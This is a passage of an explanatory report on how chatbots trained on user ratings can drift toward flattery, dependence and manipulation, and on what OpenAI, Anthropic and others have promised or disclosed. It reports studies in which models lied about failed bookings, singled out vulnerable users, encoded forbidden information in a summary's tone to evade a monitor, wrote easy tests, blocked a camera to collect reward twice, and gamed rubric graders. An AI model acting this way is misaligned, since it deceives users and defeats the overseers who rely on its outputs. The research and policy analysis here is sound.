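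Testing releases this way also puts less optimization pressure on the measure. Meta's heart training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, so the chatbot had more than a million chances to learn what the heart predictor scored highly. A developer that tests one release a month gets twelve yes-or-no results a year. A company that keeps submitting candidates until one passes is still optimizing for the test, but much more slowly.

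The main drawback is the time required. Typical platform experiments last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and the workshop's experts thought effects seldom change direction after that. They cite, among other evidence, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which found that decisions made after two weeks of testing at Netflix would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. A short test may therefore be enough for most changes to a chatbot, such as a faster reply or a new button.

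Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and sycophancy is arguably such a change. When the search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more time on it than the comparison group. A chatbot that gave vaguer answers might likewise look more popular for a few weeks because users had to ask again.

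Even an effect that never changes direction can take a while to appear. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it builds up exponentially, a two-week test will detect 29% of the final effect and a six-month test 98%. A surrogate index can shorten the wait, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that its margins of error often look too small because they leave out the chance that the index is wrong.

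The developer also has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. Suppose it blocks a release only if the survey shows a statistically significant fall in wellbeing. With 500 answers per version, the survey would miss a real fall of 0.1 standard deviations about two times in three, and the developer would release the harmful version. It could also improve its chances of approval by surveying fewer people. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any fall is smaller than a limit set in advance, so a survey too small to show this would delay the release.

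## Whether later signals are harder to game

A signal that is hard for a chatbot to influence may still be easy for a company to manipulate through the wording or timing of its survey questions. A developer games its own measure if it surveys too few people to detect a fall in wellbeing and then releases the new version. Training can also teach a chatbot to game a measure without anyone at the company intending it. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts.

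### When training favours the bias

The founder's rating of the advice, two months later, is a sum of two parts:

later rating = true benefit + bias

A user's rating reflects both the true benefit, which is how much the advice helped her, and bias, which is everything else that raises or lowers the rating. Part of the bias, such as the effect of her mood that day, has nothing to do with the chatbot and averages out over many users. The rest depends on what the chatbot has told her, and training can increase it.

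Training favours the more flattering of two answers whenever its extra bias is larger than its shortfall in benefit. If candid advice has 4 points of benefit and no bias, and flattery has 2 points of benefit and 2.5 points of bias, flattery scores higher, 4.5 to 4.

Across a large set of possible answers, the result depends on how much each part varies. Let s be the standard deviation of benefit across the answers, t the standard deviation of bias, and ρ the correlation between benefit and bias. Assuming straight-line relationships, choosing answers that rate one point higher changes their average benefit by

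(s² + ρst) / (s² + t² + 2ρst)

Higher ratings go with lower benefit when ρt is below −s, where s and t are the standard deviations of benefit and bias, and ρ is their correlation. This requires bias to vary more than benefit and to tend to be larger in less helpful answers. For example, if s is 1, t is 2 and ρ is −0.6, each extra point of rating comes with an average loss of about 0.08 points of benefit. If a delay cuts t to 0.5 and leaves s and ρ unchanged, each extra point comes with an average gain of about 1.1 points.

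A delay can therefore help without removing the bias. As long as bias varies less than benefit, choosing higher-rated answers raises the average benefit, however the two are correlated. But the formula describes only answers the chatbot already gives. Training produces new ones, some of which may be far more biased than any in the original set.

### What a delay exposes

Delaying the rating reduces the bias from false promises, provided the user sees the result. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, buyers' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate approval did not correlate significantly with how well the buyers had done, and the average rating fell by more than a point once they saw the outcome.

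Delaying a rating does less to make it accurate if the chatbot has changed the standard the user judges by. Suppose the founder has 60 subscribers after three months, and the chatbot has spent those months telling her that most new food businesses get fewer than 50. She may rate its original advice highly, even though her plan needed 400.

Dependence can also keep ratings high. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance on Claude. Some people asked whether to shower or eat first, some dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, and others worried about reaching their message limit. In roughly a quarter of the patterns the researchers identified, support from other people had collapsed. The researchers had no later ratings from these users, but someone who feels unable to manage without a chatbot is unlikely to rate it poorly, however long the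 developer waits.

The chatbot may also help the user interpret what happened. If the business fails and the founder asks the chatbot why, it could blame a supplier and praise her courage. She might then rate its advice well because she no longer connects that advice with the failure.

Even a simple nudge can still affect users after a short delay. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) tested chatbot messages that invoked authority, urgency or other people's approval. It reports that the messages still affected behaviour a week later, and that people exposed repeatedly recovered less. A developer can limit all these biases by asking about things the user can count, such as subscribers or missed rent payments, but many of the benefits people want from advice can't be counted.

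### Rewards that a chatbot can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) described a general form of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that gives every event a score. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI system can change. An event that scored badly before the change can then score well after it.

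In one example, a recommendation system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob always reports his reactions honestly. He scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but once converted he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, converting him scores higher by the third video, when the total reaches +100.

Another example more closely resembles a follow-up rating. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It ends up supporting her unhealthy eating, and she really is satisfied. A later survey would show no problem, even though the Alice who made the request would have been horrified.

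Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgments should count. Counting only the final judgment, as a follow-up rating does, gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people, because their earlier judgments are ignored. They see a similar problem in ordinary RLHF, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A longer delay doesn't stop the system from influencing the final judgment.

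A developer could count only a user's initial judgment, for example by asking users to state their goals at sign-up and scoring every later answer against them. This removes the direct reward for changing a user's mind, but a therapy chatbot might then keep encouraging an unhealthy way of thinking that the user endorsed at the start and would otherwise have outgrown.

The most cautious of the eight rules allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. In Bob's case, this means the system can only do nothing. Tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people, so a rule against all influence would exclude much of what users want.

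These are toy examples with invented scores. They prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often a real chatbot would change people in these ways.

### Early experiments with user feedback

Later that year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training could produce such influence. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, personal decisions and politics.

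Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned harmful ways to earn approval, even when only 2% of the simulated users in the emotional-support setting would reward such behavior. It used cues to identify those users and behaved badly with them, but continued to give everyone else appropriate advice, so an average over all users would barely have changed.

Delaying the rating might fix only part of the problem in the booking experiment. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had worked. A traveller would discover this lie when they looked for their ticket, so a later rating could reflect it. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to discourage people from booking at all. A later rating might miss this, because someone talked out of booking never finds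 out that the booking would have failed.

Adding standard safety examples also did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have led the developer to underestimate the problem.

Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal much more about themselves, and follow-up ratings would often come from users whose history the chatbot has stored for months. This gives it more opportunity to tailor its influence to each rater.

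All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad advice. Milder examples have since appeared in real products, in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and Meta's training on heart reactions, but neither showed that a commercial chatbot had learned to single out vulnerable users.

### When changing the user starts to pay

The optimization horizon is how far into the future scores count toward the credit an action receives in training. If the horizon is one reply, the chatbot is rewarded only for that reply's score, but if it is a year, the chatbot can be rewarded for anything that raises the user's scores during that year.

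Suppose that making a user more dependent costs a chatbot 3 rating points in the early conversations, because she finds it pushy, and adds 0.2 points to every conversation afterwards. Changing her pays only if

0.2 × number of later conversations > 3

Suppose a behavior lowers a chatbot's score by 3 points in one conversation but raises it by 0.2 points in each later one. If the chatbot were also scored on weekly conversations over the following year, the behavior would raise its total score by 7.4 points (52 × 0.2 − 3).

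Carroll and colleagues studied a simplified case in which a person can change once and can't change back. They proved that if the average score after the change is higher than the best possible average without it, changing the person is the best strategy over a long enough horizon. A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that take many conversations.

Training with a longer horizon can discourage clickbait by including the trust a site loses when its headlines mislead readers. Training with a short horizon favours misleading headlines because they earn clicks before that loss shows up. Carroll and colleagues note that clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

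A longer horizon therefore helps when the harm eventually lowers the score, as with clickbait or a false promise about a product. It makes things worse when the influence itself keeps the score high, as with the conversion of Bob or a chatbot that makes users dependent or lowers their standards.

For chatbots, the argument is still mostly theoretical. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and didn't see much more harmful behaviour than with one or two. Training was unstable at the longer horizons, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a better training method.

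### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

A developer could keep the horizon short and get the foresight from somewhere else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary training raises the sum of present and future rewards, while their method raises only the present reward plus an approval score:

ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

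MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. An overseer sets the approval score a₁ by estimating how useful the step will be, without seeing what follows.

The small-business adviser could oversee the founder's chatbot and score each reply by how much she expects it to help the founder over the coming year. The founder's later ratings would not count toward the chatbot's reward. If a January reply made the founder dependent on the chatbot and led her to rate it highly in June, that reply would be rewarded only if the adviser had approved of it.

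Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score in training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back.

In another setting, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected applicants using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always gave the right decision, while cash flow did only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model trained with MONA didn't learn this code and did about as well as possible without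 using nationality.

The third setting was a simple grid in which a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block a camera so it could collect the reward twice. MONA prevented this, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced both results.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The model learned to use the tone of the summary to steer the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

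Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the method that Liang and colleagues proposed. Keeping the chatbot's claims out of the simulated outcome stops them from distorting that outcome, but the chatbot can still influence the standards the user judges it by. This hardly matters for a single purchase, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but over a simulated year of advice the chatbot could change what the user counts as a good year.

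MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer wouldn't have understood in advance. The chatbot can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve ordinary sycophancy. They also advise against using it on the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring sufficient.

Letting raters see outcomes helps against a single flattering answer, whereas MONA helps against influence built up over many conversations. A developer could get some of both benefits by using each follow-up rating to train only the conversation it concerns. Training could then penalize January advice that turned out badly, without rewarding a flattering conversation in March for raising the January rating.

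### When harmed users don't answer

A chatbot can also score well because the people it harmed have stopped answering surveys. In an invented example, a developer compares two chatbots with 1,000 users each. Harmed users would rate either chatbot 2 out of 5, but only 2% of them answer the survey, compared with 10% of other users.

| | Flattering chatbot | Candid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed users (would rate it 2) | 300 | 100 |
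| Other users | 700 (would rate it 4.5) | 900 (would rate it 4) |
| True average | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| Answers from harmed users | 6 | 2 |
| Answers from other users | 70 | 90 |
| Average in the survey | 4.30 | 3.96 |

The candid chatbot has the higher true average, but the flattering one scores a third of a point higher in the survey, even though nobody has lied or changed their standards. The candid chatbot would score higher only if at least 8.6% of harmed users answered, which is close to the response rate for everyone else.

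Weighting the answers by response rate would recover the true averages only if the developer knew who had been harmed, which it usually doesn't. The developer could instead choose a small random sample and keep contacting those people, paying them if necessary, until nearly all had answered.

It should also compare the share of ratings at 2, which shows the difference in harm better than the average does. The flattering chatbot harmed three times as many people, but its other users enjoyed it more, so even the true averages differ by only 0.05. In the survey, 2s make up 7.9% of ratings for the flattering chatbot and 2.2% for the candid one, so this measure ranks them correctly despite the missing answers.

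### Answers that sound expert

Grading a chatbot doesn't make experts dependent on it, and the developer can pay them to finish. But a language model usually does most of the grading, and the chatbot can learn during training to exploit that model's mistakes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a grading model to score each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different companies used the same rubrics to grade its answers to test questions. The researchers then counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three stronger models.

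With a weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The graders often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, treated an implied claim as if it were stated, or accepted an answer that was on topic but didn't make the required point. On the founder's rubric, a reply might earn the 5 points for calculating when her savings would run out just by telling her to monitor them.

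Better grading solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare answers from before and after training with the stronger medical grader. The models chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it.

| Quality, on a 7-point scale, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
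| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote longer answers with more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. A hurried reader can mistake such an answer for a careful expert's work.

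The study can't prove that the rubrics' balance caused the decline, and its judges were language models. But HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, has a similar but milder imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain.

A model can also try to persuade the grader directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could win credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. It fixed this by making the grader quote the text that met each criterion, and removing the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. This stops answers from earning credit just by claiming to deserve it, but the grader could still quote a confident false statement as meeting a criterion.

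### How a company can choose its result

None of these safeguards prevents a company from choosing a convenient measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four ways a platform can use a measure. It can set the measure as a company-wide goal, use it to compare several months' changes against a group that didn't receive them, use it to decide whether to launch a single feature, or include it as one term in a ranking formula. A chatbot company could give wellbeing a small weight in the reward and truthfully say that it optimizes for wellbeing, even if it decides what to release based on revenue and daily use.

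According to Cunningham and colleagues, a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. That choice served a reasonable purpose, but a company could use the same method to justify a flattering chatbot. Users might agree that the chatbot "supports my goals" but give a less favorable answer if asked when it last told them they were wrong.

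The company also decides when to ask. A week after quitting, the founder may feel relieved and still have most of her savings, but four months later she may be unable to pay the rent. Her answers would be honest both times, and the company could defend choosing either date.

The company's choice of whom to survey can matter even more. Suppose every harmed user in the example above had left, and the company surveyed only current users. Even if all of them answered, the flattering chatbot would score 4.5 and the candid one 4. Companies ordinarily survey "active users", so the omission would be easy to miss.

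A company that tries four question wordings at five different times has 20 results to choose from. If a new chatbot is no different from the old one, each comparison still has a 2.5% chance of significantly favouring the new one at the usual threshold. If the results were independent, the company would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result, which it could publish alone.

It is harder for outsiders to notice the validation target, which is the later outcome a company uses to decide whether a survey question is good. If the target is retention, as it was for the Meta researchers' question about coming back, the company may discard a question about regret even when users answer it accurately. The remaining survey would appear to measure what users value, but the company would have selected its questions to agree with the business goal.

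Companies can also choose defaults that suit them. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta figures on a setting that hides like counts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. A company could offer a wellbeing mode that is off by default, then cite the low uptake as evidence that users don't want one.

A company can also collect a good measure and ignore it. One Facebook document described measures of how users felt about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." That was probably true, but a company that disregards bad news because the measure is noisy will follow whichever measure is precise, usually engagement.

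### Combining signals and holding some back

| Signal | Gaming it makes harder | What the chatbot can still exploit | What the company can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Answers that are visibly wrong or unhelpful | Flattery, false promises | Which ratings to count |
| Follow-up rating | False promises whose results users see | Lowered standards, dependence, excuses, missing answers | Wording, delay, whom to ask |
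| Simulated hindsight | False promises, before anyone acts on them | Errors in the simulation, the simulated user's standards | The simulator and how far ahead it looks |
| Reported wellbeing, compared between random groups | Praise for the chatbot without any gain in the user's life | Lowered standards, harm to a small minority | The scale, timing and subgroups |
| Expert judgment | Flattery that an outsider can recognize | Expert-sounding style, gaps in the rubric | The experts, criteria and grader |

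Because these weaknesses differ, one signal can reveal a problem that another misses. A dependent user may rate her chatbot highly, but a psychologist who reads a sample of such conversations could notice the dependence. A long answer may score well on a rubric despite containing a mistake, but someone who acts on the mistake may report it later.

Requiring a minimum score on every signal makes the combination harder to game than adding the scores together. But a developer that trains on all its signals will still favour answers that exploit the weaknesses of all of them at once, and will have no independent measure left to detect this with.

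A developer can check for gaming by keeping some measures out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a check for rubrics. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. If the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably learning what the training judge rewards. The method also varies the criteria during training, which makes it harder for the model to adapt to a fixed list.

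The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows why the held-out measure must differ in kind from those used in training. Their stronger judges caught the weak grader's errors using the same rubric, but found the decline in quality only without it. Similarly, a second satisfaction survey might repeat the errors of the first if the chatbot had lowered everyone's standards. A developer that trains on follow-up ratings and rubrics could hold out experts' open-ended judgments of whole conversations and countable results such as missed rent payments.

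Developers can also use held-out measures to decide when to stop training. In the medical run with the weak grader, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, even though its training score was still rising.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable if a developer uses it too often to choose between versions. If 20 equally good versions differ in their held-out scores only by chance, the best score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above that version's true level on average. The developer will then overestimate the version it releases, so it needs to check the winner on a fresh sample of users or questions. Before training starts, it also has to name the held-out measure, the people it will ask and the date it will ask them. Otherwise it could search for a favourable check, just as it could search for a favourable survey.

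## What developers promised and what they have disclosed

Outsiders can check whether a developer kept to such a plan only if the developer publishes it. So far, developers have mostly published aims, which don't show whether they measure their progress, whether the measurements affect training, or what the results were.

### OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it said it was changing how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." It didn't define satisfaction, give the weight, or say what period counted as long-term.

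On May 2, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release "even when metrics like A/B testing look good," and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It has since announced some small changes of tone, such as a "more conversational" default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in its January 2026 release notes. The promise to block releases is harder to check, because release notes cover only released versions.

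OpenAI came closest to reporting progress on the April promise in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback," without describing the change, and that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." It also said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for."

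In the same post, OpenAI said it also tracked how many people came back each day, week or month, and treated their return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But that spring, the flattering candidate version HH had brought people back more often, which suggested that returning was not a reliable sign of usefulness. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI began tracking such figures in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company that it later bought.

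Time spent and return visits can move in opposite directions. Someone who plans a trip with ChatGPT in one 40-minute session a week spends more time on it than someone who spends two minutes every day asking for reassurance about a relationship. But the second person comes back seven times as often. A company could encourage that habit and still truthfully say that it doesn't optimize for time spent.

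In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on return visits.

OpenAI also publishes usage data in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that users tend to use ChatGPT more often over time, and for more kinds of task. Searches found no such figures for long-term satisfaction, no wording for a survey that measures it, and no record of how much weight it gets in training. One of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with major models, might contain such a detail. But the results on mental health and emotional reliance described earlier came from clinicians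 and automated graders, not from users looking back on their conversations.

### Sora's six-month test

OpenAI made a much more specific promise about Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, which it launched on September 30, 2025. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, "looking back on the past 6 months," should feel that the app had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would change the app substantially, and if that failed, it would "discontinue offering the service."

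The Sora promise included a threshold, a period and a consequence, but didn't specify who would be surveyed. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and 300 still use it after six months. If 70% of those who stayed and 30% of those who left say it improved their lives, Sora would pass in a survey of current users but fail in a survey of everyone who tried it, with 42%. Respondents would also have to imagine six months without the app, which few people can do reliably.

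In *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI said it had built ways to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing" and offer them changes to their feed, and that it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals that could affect the feed's ranking, including views, likes, comments, remixes and a user's ChatGPT history. The list doesn't include poll answers, but OpenAI presented it as examples rather than a full account.

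OpenAI announced Sora's closure on March 24, 2026, just under six months after the app's public release. The app closed on April 26, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. Interest had also faded. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited an estimate that new downloads fell 32% between November and December. AP (2026) described concern among advocacy groups and academics about deepfakes.

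None of these reports attributed the closure to the six-month test, and searches found no published results from the test or the wellbeing polls. The closure therefore doesn't show whether Sora made people's lives better or worse.

Asking ChatGPT users to look back over six months would raise a similar problem, because the model might change during that time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so users would have been judging two or three versions together.

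### When users wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying users could keep GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in fifteen days (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again, and some tried to build their own copies.

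OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe hundreds of millions of users, which would make the number several times larger. The percentage also understates demand if it counts free users, who couldn't choose the model.

Many protesters were attached to GPT-4o, but they had other complaints too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around it or objected to losing a choice they had paid for, with one writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

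*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance. People who post in a protest aren't typical users, so neither analysis shows how common these views were among everyone who lost the model.

The protests are awkward for OpenAI, which promised in April 2025 to weight long-term satisfaction. Many of the protesters had used GPT-4o for months and still wanted it, so they would probably have given it high follow-up ratings. Taken literally, the promise was a reason to keep the model for them.

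The case for overruling users who objected to GPT-4o's removal is that the model may have helped create their attachment to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. Carroll and colleagues described this problem, in which a system influences the judgments that people later use to score it. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint from loyal customers, including those whose work it disrupted without notice.

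OpenAI could have gathered better evidence by removing GPT-4o for a random half of its users a few months before the rest. If those who lost it were lonelier at first but better off later, that would support the company's decision, whereas if they stayed worse off, that would strengthen the protesters' case. Searches found no published comparison of this kind.

OpenAI eventually retired the model but gave users more control over the warmth and enthusiasm of its successors. It also cited "the principle of treating adults like adults." Users who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could now get one, but the controls wouldn't necessarily satisfy those who felt they had lost a particular companion.

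### Anthropic's standard for engagement and reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a document Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. It says Claude should not flatter users or encourage "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in their genuine interest. If people keep coming back to Claude, it should be because Claude adds something to their lives, as a good friend does, and not out of compulsion.

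In the constitution, Askell and colleagues accept forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection." For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

In most conversations, nobody asks the user to reflect, so Claude has to guess what they would endorse. Askell and colleagues also want people to "leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off." Flattery can make people feel that way too, so the feeling would be a poor test of whether Claude had followed the rest of their advice.

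Anthropic has disclosed more about a narrower goal, reducing sycophancy. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it used an automated classifier to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, against 9% when they did not.

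Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the kinds of pushback that had led to sycophancy. For training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution. In a stress test on real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautioned that much else had changed between the models, so it couldn't say how much the new training data had contributed.

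In this case, Anthropic published a measurement, how it used the measurement in training, and a result. But the measurement was a model's judgment of the replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone repaired a relationship or regretted ending one. Anthropic acknowledged this and suggested following up with people after they receive guidance. It could do so with its automated interviewer, which it built partly to learn what people do after a conversation. Anthropic collects account data along with the interview answers, which could help researchers compare the answers with people's use of Claude but would also make the records more sensitive.

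In December 2026, Anthropic published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study that asked about 2,000 Claude users about their lives. It found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This is an association, so people who were already doing well may have used AI more deliberately. Searches found no indication that Anthropic had used the answers in training.

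An experiment by outside researchers suggests that the amount of use can also matter. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16). The longer break also increased the time people spent socializing. Most participants (84.4%) had used AI mainly for productivity, and some reported asking other people for help instead during the break.

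Rating individual answers would miss this effect. The meal-kit founder might get excellent advice from a chatbot and therefore never call a friend who runs a restaurant.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Searches found no comparable commitment by Google, Meta or Microsoft to train chatbots on long-term satisfaction, and none covering the personal agents launched in 2026, which carry out tasks for their users. The searches may have missed one. A promise not to optimize for time spent would mean little for an agent, because it can work while the user is away, and the user can come to depend on it without spending much time in the app.

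The Google DeepMind trial described earlier measured regret about sharing personal information, and Meta reported what happened when it trained chatbots to earn more hearts. Meta also launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) discussed it alongside Sora, but searches found no test for Vibes like Sora's six-month question.

| Product or company | Stated aim | Measurement | Use in training or ranking | Published results |
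|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Long-term satisfaction | Return visits; long-term measures not described | "Changed how we use feedback"; no weight found | Usage data and expert-based tests; no satisfaction result found |
| Sora | Most users better off after six months | Wellbeing polls announced; no wording found | Polls not among the listed ranking signals | None found |
| Claude | Long-term flourishing; reliance that users would endorse | Sycophancy classifier; wellbeing study | Artificial conversations based on sycophancy findings | Sycophancy rates; wellbeing study |
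| Meta AI | None found | Hearts, chosen because they predict return | Yes, in two test versions | More hearts, lower helpfulness scores |
| Google | None found | Regret about sharing information, in a research trial | None found | No significant difference in regret |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | None found | None found |

### Whether long-term satisfaction pays

OpenAI argues that its interests coincide with its users'. It wrote in August 2025 that if ChatGPT helps people, they will "decide to subscribe for the long haul." Subscription pricing gives this argument some support, because someone on a fixed monthly plan pays the same whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, and the thousand cost more to answer. The company therefore gains more from her renewing than from her staying in a long conversation. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also supports the argument,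 since watch time fell at first but had more than recovered after three months.

The argument is weaker when a company needs results quickly. If a change to ChatGPT in mid-October had followed YouTube's pattern, it might have reduced use for much of the time before the memo's year-end deadline. The argument also fails when people don't notice the harm, because someone who depends on a flattering chatbot will renew her subscription too.

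Advertising gives a company a reason to want people to use its product more. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would put user trust and experience above revenue. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It planned to keep ads off its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and away from the topics of health, mental health and politics. When the test began, OpenAI also let free users turn ads off if they accepted fewer daily messages.

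Even so, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document with prices as low as $15 per thousand ad views. At that price, a user who saw ten to twenty ads a day would bring in $4.50 to $9 a month. OpenAI has also introduced charging for clicks, which rewards conversations that lead to purchases. The founder's question is about business, not health or politics, and a reply that encourages her to start may create more openings for ads for packaging or loans than one that tells her to wait.

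Anthropic has promised not to put ads in Claude. In February 2026, it argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create "an incentive to optimize for engagement." Anthropic has also used the promise as a selling point, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a Super Bowl campaign built around it. Forrester also notes that Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot chatbot. Going without ads removes one incentive to seek engagement, but Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it still benefits when people come back.

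Companies can also change their minds. Altman once called advertising a "last resort," according to The Next Web. When OpenAI launched Sora, it blamed many problems with other apps on business models that conflicted with users' wellbeing. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT less than four months later.

### What an auditor would need to see

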